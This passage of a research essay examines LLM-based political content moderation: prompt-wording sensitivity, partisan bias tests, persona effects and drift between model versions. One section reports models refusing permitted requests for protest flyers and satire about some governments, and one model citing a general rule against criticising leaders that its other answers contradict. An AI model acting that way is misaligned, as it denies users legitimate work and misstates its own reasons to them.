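Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring methods have led researchers to overstate models' sensitivity to prompt wording. Older scoring software looks for an exact string or compares the probabilities of fixed answer options, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it unexpectedly. Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six standard tests, each in twelve prompt templates. On one science test, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates for Google's small Gemma 2 model was 0.28 under the older scoring, but 0.005 when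 a second language model judged the answers by meaning.

This is good evidence that some early reports were exaggerated. It may also explain part of the variation on Reddit, where JSON templates produced the most readable answers and, in three of four models, the best scores. But the argument is less reassuring for moderation, because a platform that reads its verdict from the probabilities of two answer tokens is using a form of the older scoring. If a new template shifts those probabilities, it can lead the platform to remove a post.

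In the same study, human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. On a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%. These questions have agreed answers, so verdicts on contested posts could well be less stable.

Verdict flips seem to concentrate on difficult items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two responses under two prompts intended to be equivalent. The prompts produced the same majority choice on eight of ten questions for one model and seven of ten for the other, and the less stable prompt caused the most instability on questions that were already borderline. Ten questions are too few to estimate a flip rate, and one prompt also asked for step-by-step evaluation, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing.

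*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) instead divides the variation in the probability that a model assigns to "hate" by source. The largest source was uncertainty about borderline items. Every feature of the prompt had a statistically detectable effect, but none dominated. This result follows partly from the measure, which gives a verdict with probability p a variance of p(1 − p). That variance is largest at 0.5, whether or not anyone changes the prompt. Still, a small change in the prompt's wording can move a post near 0.5 across the threshold.

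### Tests on political text

The test by Mamaev and colleagues is the most useful for current models, because it compares rewording a definition with replacing it. They took 25 competing definitions of six concepts (protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news) from published datasets and studies. Three models decided whether each text met the definition, didn't meet it, or lacked the information needed to tell. The researchers also paraphrased seven of the definitions twice each without changing their requirements.

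Two of the reworded definitions were of protest, one from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Dataset (ACLED) and the other from the Mass Mobilization dataset. Rewording them changed these shares of labels:

| Definition reworded | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 6.2% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| Mass Mobilization | 5.1% | 9.9% | 7.6% |

Sonnet 5 is a recent commercial model, so its 16.5% is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem. However, the comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because the researchers ran the other two models with settings that make output nearly repeatable but couldn't fix Sonnet's settings, and they gave it up to 50 texts at a time. Some of its labels would have changed even with an identical prompt.

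When the researchers asked what the protest and assassination definitions required, each model answered at least 48 of 50 questions correctly, so misunderstanding the definitions does not explain why the models' verdicts changed. A model can describe a rule accurately and still apply it differently after the rule is paraphrased.

Replacing one definition with a competing one always changed more labels than paraphrasing did, by a factor of 1.8 to 7. This counts in favour of policy-as-prompt, since the models responded more to what the rule required than to how it was phrased. But changes in phrasing can still mislead a platform about the effect of revising a rule. If 8% of verdicts change after the revision, and a paraphrase alone would have changed 6%, the platform can't attribute most of the change to the new rule.

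Hate speech, the concept closest to content moderation, was the least sensitive to a change of definition, with sensitivity as low as 2.9% in one model. The comments were a random sample, so most were probably acceptable under every definition. The protest texts are news reports rather than users' posts, but they deliberately included disputed cases, such as strikes and very small crowds, and in that respect they are more like contested political speech.

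Small changes in labels can also alter conclusions about a whole dataset. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, using 18 models and several prompts. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even the best models led to the wrong statistical conclusion about 31% of the time.

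Errors were much more common when the model and prompt were deliberately selected to produce them. Some combination produced a statistically significant effect in 94.4% of cases where no real effect existed, and reversed the direction of the effect in 68.3% of cases where one did. These figures include the choice of model, so they overstate what rewording alone can do.

Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. This means that no style of prompt was reliably safer than another. Wording can still change the result, so someone who tries ten prompts can pick the one that gives the result they want. A platform that uses a model to measure how much hateful content it hosts, as Meta has begun to do for violating content, could try several equivalent policies and publish the lowest count. Nobody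 outside the platform could tell unless it also disclosed the versions it rejected.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to write the policy more clearly. Bullet points did best in the Spotify experiment. The detailed codebook used by He and colleagues was somewhat more stable than a compact one, with 21.2% of labels changing when the entries were reversed, compared with 25.5%. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that models generally became less sensitive as definitions included more information. But definitions that differed in substance, such as one that covered implicit hate and one that listed exceptions, still led to different answers.

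Clearer wording helps when the model has misinterpreted the rule or when the rule's scope was unclear. It can't settle an issue that the policy's writers have left open. Palla and colleagues, like Neumann and colleagues, worry that rules will gradually be written to suit what models process well. A ban on listed phrases would probably produce fewer flips than a ban on calls for exclusion, but it would miss most such calls, and the improved flip rate would hide those misses.

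Worked examples can greatly improve accuracy. When Mishra and colleagues added similar, already labelled reports to the prompt, Mistral-7B's F1 on political violence in Pakistan rose from 0.55 to 0.77, but randomly chosen examples made results worse in every comparison. He and colleagues tested consistency by changing only the order of the permitted labels, and found that models given examples but no definitions were less consistent than models given the detailed codebook.

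Examples in a prompt can also outweigh the written policy, as the relabelling tests by Mishra and colleagues showed. A model given many examples might therefore reach the same verdicts when the policy's wording changes because it is mostly copying the examples.

*Case as Judge* (2026) goes further and removes the policy prompt. The system stores past cases with their labels, and each case that is similar enough to a new post counts as one vote. To change the policy, staff relabel the stored cases. Rephrasing the policy can't affect the verdict because no model reads a policy at that stage. The verdict is instead sensitive to which cases are stored and how similarity is measured, and users can no longer check a decision against a policy text.

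Another common suggestion is to have the model reason before it answers, which can make a poor moderator much better. In the tests by Hu, Llama-3.1-8B flagged most harmless items, while a version trained to reason flagged only 17% of them but missed more violations (21%, up from 8%). Reasoning doesn't necessarily make verdicts more consistent, though. In the study by He and colleagues, adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed codebook slightly reduced agreement across different orders of its entries, from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.75. These are small models, and newer ones trained extensively to reason may do better. The reasoning can also hide instability, because a reader who sees a fluent argument for removing a post won't know that another wording would have produced an equally fluent argument for keeping it.

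A platform could instead run several wordings and take a majority vote. Gomez and colleagues mention the same idea for classifiers, with a vote across competing models. How well it works depends on how divided the wordings are. If 90% of a large pool of equivalent wordings flag a post, two wordings drawn at random disagree on it 18% of the time, while the majority votes of two separate panels of eleven almost never disagree. If only 60% flag it, the two wordings disagree 48% of the time and the two panels 37%. Voting therefore removes most accidental changes of verdict but does little for the posts that divide the wordings most evenly, and a panel of eleven takes eleven times as much computation.

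A platform that keeps only the winning verdict also loses useful information, because a six-to-five vote and a unanimous one then look the same to the user and to an auditor. The platform could record the split and send close votes to a person. Hu found that setting aside the items on which a model was least confident reduced the error rate on the rest for every model tested, though by varying amounts. If a commercial model's token probabilities aren't available, the platform could use disagreement between wordings instead. This would miss any post on which the model makes the same mistake under every wording.

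None of this helps if staff keep editing the prompt without recording the changes. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every edit and the reason for it. They acknowledge that logging every comma would be a burden, but that omitting small edits could make shifts in enforcement impossible to trace. To decide which edits matter, the platform can rerun a fixed set of posts, including contested ones, after each edit. If the new prompt changes clearly more verdicts than a repeat run of the old one, the platform can treat the edit as a change of policy.

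## Whether models treat the political sides alike

A platform can also test a model by keeping the policy's wording the same and changing the politics of the post. If the model flags "Labour voters are vermin" but allows "Conservative voters are vermin", it has treated like cases differently, whichever verdict is right. Researchers have found partisan differences in several language models, but those models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the researchers gave them a platform's written moderation policy to apply.

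### Where a difference can enter

A model's verdict might depend on the group a post attacks, the apparent party of its author, its topic or the view it expresses. Testing for each of these requires a different kind of pair:

| What differs | One post | The other post |
|---|---|---|
| Group attacked | "Labour voters are vermin" | "Conservative voters are vermin" |
| Author's apparent party | "Send them all back", from a profile that mentions Labour | The same words, from a profile that mentions the Conservatives |
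| Topic | "You haven't got a clue", in a thread about immigration | The same words, in a thread about football |
| View expressed | "Deport everyone whose asylum claim fails" | "Let everyone whose asylum claim fails stay" |

Views are harder to swap than party names, because a rule may legitimately treat two opposing views differently. The rule in the running example bans calls to exclude people because of their national origin, but not calls to admit them. A model that flags "Send all the Poles back" and allows "Let all the Poles stay" is therefore applying the rule correctly. The rule restricts one side of the argument more than the other, and any complaint about that should go to the people who wrote it. The two posts about failed asylum claims make a fairer pair, because the rule permits both.

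The group a post attacks also tends to correlate with the view it expresses. Most people who insult Labour voters, for example, are not Labour voters. A model that is quicker to flag attacks on the left therefore protects the left and removes more posts by the right. This can be described as either bias towards the left or bias against the right.

A topic effect need not favour either party. If a model flags political speech more readily than other speech, people on every side have less freedom to argue about immigration than about football.

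Counting the posts removed from each side can't show whether a model treats the sides alike, because one side's users may break the rules more often. Matched pairs avoid this problem.

### The matched-pair test

Suppose a platform writes 1,000 pairs of posts. In each pair, one post attacks the left and the other attacks the right in the same words. The model gives these invented results:

| | Flags the attack on the right | Allows the attack on the right |
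|---|---|---|
| Flags the attack on the left | 90 | 38 |
| Allows the attack on the left | 22 | 850 |

The model flags 128 attacks on the left and 112 on the right. Two summary figures follow:

net gap = (38 − 22) / 1,000 = 1.6 percentage points

pairs treated unequally = (38 + 22) / 1,000 = 6%

McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily explain the net gap. It ignores the 940 pairs in which both posts got the same verdict. If the party attacked made no difference, each of the other 60 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 30 to 30. The test measures how far the actual split is from that:

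chi-square = (38 − 22)² / (38 + 22) = 256 / 60 = 4.27

If party made no difference, a value this large would turn up about 4% of the time (p is about 0.04), just below the usual 5% limit. A common correction for small counts, which reduces the difference from 16 to 15 before squaring it, lowers the chi-square to 3.75 and raises p to just above 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.1 to 3.1 points, so the true gap could be negligible or twice the estimate.

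Small audits can easily miss a gap of this size. With half as many pairs, and the mismatched ones split 19 to 11, the gap would still be 1.6 points, but p would be about 0.14. A platform that tested 500 pairs could report finding no statistically significant bias, but that result would not show that the model was even-handed.

A platform should publish both the net gap and the share of pairs treated unequally, because each can hide a problem that the other reveals. If the 60 unequal pairs had split 30 to 30, the net gap would be zero, yet the model would still have treated 6% of pairs unequally. Some unequal pairs may reflect only the instability in the model's decisions that also appears when someone resubmits identical posts. That instability should affect both sides equally, so it makes a real gap harder to detect but should not create one.

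The two posts in a pair also have to be alike in every way that matters under the policy. "The government has wrecked the health service, and Labour should be ashamed" makes sense only while Labour is in power, so changing the party to the Conservatives would make the post confusing as well as change its target. Some slogans have no counterpart on the other side. If testers drop such cases, they are left with generic insults, which are easier to match but may also be easier to judge. In countries with more than two main parties, testers can write a version of each post for every party and use Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two versions.

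In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to the Republican fundraising platform WinRed might be unsafe but gave no warning for similar links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026). OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. The difference mattered to the campaigns, but a single unplanned comparison can't show how often such differences occur or which side they usually favour. A warning about a link may also depend on technical information about the website rather than a judgement of anyone's speech.

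### Attacks on the left and the right

In *Danger in the Machine*, an early large-scale test from January 2023, Rozado (2023) combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 hostile sentences. He submitted each sentence to OpenAI's moderation system many times, changing only the group it described, for dozens of groups. On average, the system gave higher hate scores to sentences about liberals than to the same sentences about conservatives, and to sentences about Democrats than to the same sentences about Republicans.

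The choice of group explained 6.6% of the variation in scores among the ideological labels and 2.4% among the party labels. Both parties ranked near the bottom of Rozado's list, far below groups such as women and Muslims. He compared average scores and did not count pairs with opposite verdicts, so his figures don't give the share of pairs treated unequally. If OpenAI's definition of hate didn't cover political groups, the right verdict was "not hate" for every sentence about either party, and the system was wrongly flagging sentences about both parties at different rates.

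The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, published the test. OpenAI has since released a newer moderation model. The old one could not accept a platform's own policy as input.

In a more recent study, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave models partisan roles. They started with 200,000 short, machine-written descriptions of imaginary people, or personas, such as a socialist who argues that free trade perpetuates inequality. Six models each took on every persona and answered the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test, which rates people from left to right on economics and, separately, from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, the researchers selected sets of 400 personas with extreme positions and had the model moderate posts in those roles.

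Giving a model a political persona barely changed its overall accuracy. On 10,000 texts, some of them hateful, Qwen2.5-32B was right 80.8% of the time without a persona and 81.3% with one, averaged across personas at the political extremes. But Llama-3.1-70B flagged more of the texts when playing libertarian-left personas (36.7%) than when playing authoritarian-right ones (31.5%). Its accuracy was still similar, at 77.9% and 78.9% respectively, because the additional flags caught more hate but also more harmless text.

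The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that annotators had labelled as hateful attacks on political groups. This time the personas came from the far left and far right of the economic scale. The table shows the percentage of posts that each model flagged in each role:

| Group attacked | Llama 8B, left | Llama 8B, right | Qwen 32B, left | Qwen 32B, right | Llama 70B, left | Llama 70B, right |
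|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66 | 48 | 54 | 37 | 70 | 51 |
| Communists | 65 | 43 | 51 | 39 | 69 | 55 |
| Democrats | 55 | 42 | 50 | 44 | 65 | 49 |
| Left-wingers | 61 | 42 | 48 | 35 | 61 | 41 |
| Right-wingers | 57 | 43 | 44 | 50 | 63 | 76 |
| Republicans | 51 | 41 | 45 | 51 | 56 | 68 |
| Conservatives | 56 | 42 | 43 | 51 | 54 | 62 |

Only the persona varies within a row, but the posts differ between rows, so the table can't show whether a model is stricter about attacks on liberals than about equally hostile attacks on conservatives.

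In the smallest model, left-wing personas led to more flags whichever group the post attacked, much as a lower flagging threshold would. In the two larger models, whether they led to more or fewer flags depended on the group attacked. Llama 70B flagged attacks on each side more often when playing a role from that side. It flagged 61% of attacks on left-wingers in a left-wing role and 41% in a right-wing one. It flagged 76% of attacks on right-wingers in a right-wing role and 63% in a left-wing one.

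These differences are large, but Civelli and colleagues assigned the personas to the models. Their prompt told the model to decide whether the persona would consider the text hate speech, and to reflect the persona's likely "values, biases, worldview". A model that did this well would give partisan verdicts, because real partisans judge such posts differently. The prompt did not define hate speech, and a definition might have limited those differences. The experiment shows that an instruction can make these models partisan, but it can't show which way they lean without one.

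Some of the personas also have little to do with politics. One labelled libertarian left is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball, and one labelled authoritarian left is a military strategist who believes in strong defence. The labels come from the answers models gave to the political test while playing each persona, so they may not match what such a person would believe.

Gianluca Demartini, who led the research, said in the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) that the study revealed "an underlying risk that LLMs will lean towards certain perspectives" when they identify hateful comments. His concern is reasonable, but the experiment supports a narrower warning about what platforms put in their prompts. To respect local norms, a platform might ask a model to judge posts as a typical community member would. If most of the community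 is on one political side, that instruction could have much the same effect as one of these personas.

Agreement between personas might reveal the problem, though overall accuracy would not. On the political posts, pairs of Llama 70B's personas from the same side agreed with a kappa of 0.58, while pairs from opposite sides agreed with a kappa of 0.41. On the general texts, where personas were grouped by their positions on both scales, the kappas were 0.88 and 0.84. The personas disagreed more on political posts, even within a side, and the gap between same-side and opposite-side agreement was wider.

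### The author's party

The best test of whether the author's party matters is by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. They took 5,000 reader comments from news sites, all of which human annotators had judged harmless, and had three models rate how toxic each one was. Before each comment they placed a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:". The comment itself never changed. Since every comment was harmless, any flag was a false positive:

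| Introduction to the comment | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone, discussing something | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| A colleague, discussing the workplace | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| A politician, discussing politics | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| A Democrat, discussing politics | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A Republican, discussing politics | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

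The Republican introduction raised Llama's false positive rate by 1.06 percentage points compared with the neutral one, with a standard error of 0.30. (As a rule of thumb, a difference of less than two standard errors could easily be chance.) The Democratic introduction raised it by 0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.28, so it may have had no effect. In GPT-4 Turbo, the Republican introduction raised the rate by 0.16 points and the Democratic one by 0.00. The 0.16-point increase is eight comments out of 5,000 and only slightly more than two standard errors. The result was clearest in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the three models, where the Republican introduction added 1.16 points and the Democratic one 0.38.

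These differences look small because nearly all the comments were plainly harmless, but some are substantial relative to the low starting rates. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 57% more comments when they were attributed to a Republican than when they were attributed to a Democrat, and Llama wrongly flagged 15% more. All three models wrongly flagged more comments attributed to Republicans, but Wang and colleagues give standard errors only for comparisons with the neutral introduction, so the uncertainty in the direct comparison between the parties is unclear.

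The experiment also found that all three models produced more false positives when the introduction described a politician discussing politics than when it described a colleague discussing the workplace. The two introductions differ in speaker as well as topic, so some of the increase may come from what the models associate with politicians.

Larger models made fewer false positives across the study, and GPT-4 Turbo had the smallest gap between the parties in this experiment. But Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that better models have weaker political associations. They had the models imagine who might have written various short, harmless comments and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo imagined a participant in a heated online debate. The situations a model imagined were more closely related to politics, debate and conspiracy theories for comments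 it had wrongly flagged than for those it had correctly passed. This difference was larger in GPT-4 Turbo than in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The researchers acknowledge that a story a model writes on request may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. The experiment with introductions is better evidence because it changed the cue and measured the effect on the verdict. But the task in its prompt was only to rate toxicity. A written rule that allows insults unless they target a protected group might reduce the influence of the author's party.

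### Party cues in immigration statements

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested how party cues affect the labelling of contested text. They repeated an earlier Austrian experiment in which ten people had labelled 200 statements on immigration from party manifestos. The task was to decide whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration and multiculturalism, and the instructions described what "positive" and "negative" meant. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, labelled every statement without a party name and with each of four party names. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" became "We Greens stand for…".

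Across the models, naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. The models also reacted to the centre-left and centre-right parties, while the people in the original experiment reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

Human judges are not neutral either, and their labels can depend on their own politics as well as the author's. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that annotators with different political identities tended to assign different labels, both to images from the United States and to text from the Netherlands. The Austrian study suggests that a model can exaggerate tendencies like these. When a negative-sounding statement carried the Freedom Party's name, the models labelled it negative almost every time, while people did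 so about 80% of the time.

Knowing the author's party can help a model interpret an ambiguous post. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could introduce a plan for housing or for deportation, and the author's party makes one reading more likely. But if a platform lets a model rely on party, it will remove some people's posts because of what other members of their party tend to mean, while giving other users the benefit of the doubt for the same words.

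The models were more likely to change their labels when a party name was added to an unclear statement, one they had labelled neutral without the name. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran a similar test on Austrian political statements about less divisive topics and found no systematic differences between the parties. An audit that used mostly uncontroversial posts could therefore miss a bias that appears in posts about immigration.

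A single overall score for agreement with human coders can also hide differences between parties. GPT-4o's agreement with the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.68 on statements carrying the centre-left party's name but only 0.37 on those carrying the Freedom Party's.

### Instructions to be even-handed

Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the model to ignore the author's party, but the party names still influenced the labels. More recent models may do better, since they respond more strongly to changes in a policy, but a platform can't assume that writing "treat all parties alike" in the prompt will work.

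Withholding the user's name and profile from the model is more reliable, because the model can't react to information it doesn't have. But the profile details that reveal a user's party may also clarify an ambiguous post, and without the profile that context is lost. The model also still sees any party names in the post itself.

None of the experiments described here tests matched political pairs under a platform's written policy. A detailed policy could narrow the gap between the parties by settling more cases explicitly, but a vague one could widen it. For example, an instruction to consider the author's intent could lead the model to draw on everything it associates with the author's party.

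The missing test would have been useful in Brazil, where prosecutors wanted to know how Meta's AI tool treats content about each presidential candidate. Meta could have taken several thousand Portuguese posts about Lula, swapped in Flávio Bolsonaro's name, and run both versions through its deployed model with the full prompt. This would have shown how many pairs the model treated unequally and in whose favour, though it would not have explained the restrictions on the campaigns' accounts. Meta would have needed fresh pairs, because a model can adapt to a test its developers use repeatedly.

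### Refusing to write criticism

Other evidence of political asymmetry comes from what models refuse to write. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 by asking for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or seldom enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of these laws apply.

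The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Adjusted for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were an estimated 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval is very wide (2.8 to 27), partly because the study covers only ten places. The association could reflect something else that the five restrictive places have in common.

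The average also combines very different models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of the requests about restrictive places and 16% of the others. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 30% and 0%. GPT-5.2 refused at nearly the same rate for both (24% and 23%), and Grok 4 Fast never refused. Requests for the models' opinions of governments showed no difference in refusals, nor did requests for material that joked about violence or justified it.

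Some models gave reasons that their other answers contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, once explaining that it could not criticise him "or any other specific political leader". Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only one of these refusals would think the model was following a general rule. A moderation model could likewise mislead users by citing a rule that it doesn't apply to everyone.

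The study can't show whether these models would flag other people's criticism of the same governments. A model that writes a flyer is helping with a protest, and its developers may have trained it to avoid that for reasons of safety, legal risk or neutrality. Moderating a flyer only requires the model to check whether the text breaks a rule. A model may therefore decline to write an insult but still correctly classify it as allowed under a policy, and one that will write almost anything may still moderate strictly. A wrongful flag can also take down something users have already published, whereas after a refusal they can write the flyer themselves or try another model.

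Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn’t Trust Chargers Fans*, found that ChatGPT refused requests at different rates depending on the user's stated politics, and even on the American football team the user supported. Political cues about a user can therefore influence a model even when no party is mentioned, which is a reason to test user profiles as well as posts. But Li, Chen and Saphra measured refusals, so their results can't be converted into rates of wrongful flags.

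A model's treatment of political topics may also depend on the language used. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition. A moderation model might likewise judge a post differently after translation, but these answers are not evidence that it does.

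The Oversight Board's researchers did use a language model, Zentropi's CoPE, as a classifier to count the refusals. They gave it written criteria for each type of request and had it label all 13,524 responses. On a separate sample of 390, it matched the human reviewers' verdicts 97% of the time. The task was easy compared with classifying contested speech, since the reviewers hardly ever disagreed about what counted as a refusal.

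The study's material would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give each of the ten models the flyers that the more willing models wrote about all ten places, along with a policy that permits criticism of any government, and ask which flyers break it. Claude Sonnet 4 might refuse to write a flyer against the Saudi crown prince but still correctly allow one that someone else posted.

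## What happens when the model changes

Tests of how a model responds to wording or to political sides apply only to the version tested, and developers replace their models often. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, as Guo points out in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026). A platform that switches to a new version can treat users' posts differently even if its policy stays the same. No published study appears to have measured this directly by running political posts through successive current models under a platform's written policy. The available evidence comes from comparisons between companies' systems and from other tasks, such as reviewing scientific papers.

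### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on about 1.3 million sentences built from templates, roughly 960,000 of them hostile. Each hostile sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 hostile phrases, usually followed by a call to act against the group. One phrase was "need to go back to where they came from", which is close to "Send them all back". The groups included Democrats, Republicans, immigrants, "woke people", and racial and religious groups.

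Four of the systems were general-purpose language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The others were the moderation services that OpenAI and Mistral offer to developers, and Google's Perspective classifier. Fasching and Lelkes asked the language models to rate each text for hate speech from 1 to 10 and to say whether it needed flagging. They supplied no written policy and deliberately left out any definition of hate speech, to see what each model would count as hate speech on its own.

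On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The size of the gap depended on the group attacked:

| Group attacked | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.94 (Mistral's service) | 0.42 (OpenAI's service) |
| Christians | 0.97 (Mistral's service) | 0.59 (GPT-4o and Perspective) |
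| Asians | 1.00 (Mistral's service) | 0.63 (Perspective) |
| Black people, named with the most severe slur | 1.00 (Mistral's service and Claude) | 0.81 (Perspective) |

Scores varied least for attacks based on sexual orientation, gender or race. They varied more for attacks on ideological groups, and most for attacks on groups defined by education or a shared interest, such as animal rights activists.

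These gaps in scores don't measure how often two systems would reach opposite verdicts on a sentence, partly because their thresholds differ. Mistral's service flagged sentences that scored above about 0.63, while OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40. A language model's rating out of ten is also a different quantity from a classifier's probability, even when both are put on the same scale.

The systems differed most on positive sentences containing slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people." For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's service averaged between 0.02 and 0.14. The gaps were similar for positive sentences about extremists. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it at 0.03. Either score could be right, because a platform that bans praise of hate groups should remove such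 a sentence, while one that bans only attacks on groups should leave it up.

A written policy would have settled that question, but the systems might still have reached different verdicts. In a pilot on 1,000 sentences, Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on the four language models, some with specific definitions of hate speech. Each model's verdicts barely changed across prompts (Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9), but the models still disagreed with one another. However, the pilot's template sentences are cruder than real political posts, and a detailed policy with exceptions gives a model more to apply than a definition does. In economics, *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* found that three frontier models given the same written rubric agreed as little as 57% of the time about how exposed work tasks are to AI.

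### Why an unchanged policy can give new verdicts

All the systems in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and the study compares different products, not successive versions of one. But a new version can differ from the old one for many of the same reasons that two companies' models differ. Retraining changes a model's weights, and training meant to improve its coding or make it more critical can also unintentionally change the point at which it calls a post hateful.

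The developer can also change the safety defaults around the model, such as standing instructions that rank above the platform's policy or filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Sometimes the model then gives no verdict. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs. Another research team found that Google's software blocked every attempt to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge answers on sensitive subjects, with safety listed as the reason. A platform has to decide in advance what happens to a post when the model doesn't judge it, and an update that causes more refusals will send more posts to that fallback.

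Companies can update a model without changing its name. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) warn in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that OpenAI's model names containing "latest" silently point to newer versions over time. Fasching and Lelkes tested OpenAI's service under such a name, so anyone repeating their test could be using a different model.

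A new model version can also make an existing removal threshold unsuitable. Suppose a platform removes posts when the model puts the probability of a violation at 0.6 or higher. The old version gives "Send them all back" 0.64 and the new one gives it 0.57. Even if both versions rank the post in the same place among all posts, the platform now leaves it up, as if it had raised the threshold.

Finally, verdicts can vary even without an update. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server that handles many requests together may change that order from one moment to the next. This can reverse a verdict only if "violation" and "allowed" are almost equally likely, which is probably more common with contested posts.

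A hosted model's performance may also vary while its version and settings stay fixed. In *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, researchers gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics task every three hours for about three months, collecting ten answers each time. Regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the average scores, which doesn't mean that accuracy swung by 20 percentage points.

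### Evidence of drift

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and it answered fewer sensitive questions. GPT-3.5 improved at the same prime-number task over those months, so a newer version could be better or worse.

Political scientists then found the same problem in text classification. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe a 2024 study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated labelling tasks with the same models over several months. The labels varied enough to change which statistical results were significant. Hosted models varied more from round to round than a pool of human coders did, but a copy of Llama running on the researchers' own computers varied less than the humans.

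Guo provides the clearest evidence on current models, although the task was reviewing scientific papers. Guo had models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using its official review form and the same prompt each time. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 meant acceptance. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected.

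Random variation can't explain a shift of that size in one direction. When Guo ran each Opus version a second time on a smaller sample of 24 papers, only one paper per version switched between accept and reject. The gap also remained when Guo told both versions that about 30% of papers are accepted and that they should rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the smaller sample, and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A platform that tells a new model to "remove only clear violations" can't assume that the model will then be as strict as the old one.

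The change was partly in what the models wrote before giving a rating. A typical Opus 5.5 review, reduced to a neutral list of points, contained 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. When another company's model rated the reviews with all scores removed, it accepted over a third of the papers based on Opus 4.6's comments and 1% based on Opus 5.5's. Adjusting a threshold would not have undone this change in the reasoning.

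The two versions still largely agreed about which of 57 papers were better, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Guo examined eleven steps between consecutive generations, and five of them changed the accepted share by 12 points or less. OpenAI's models accepted between 0% and 29% of papers in every generation.

Guo's peer-review results may overstate the problem for moderation as a whole. Nearly all the models' ratings were a 2 or a 3, on either side of the acceptance threshold, so a modest increase in severity could reverse many decisions. Most posts on a platform are not close calls, but contested posts often are, so drift on them could resemble Guo's results more than drift on ordinary posts would.

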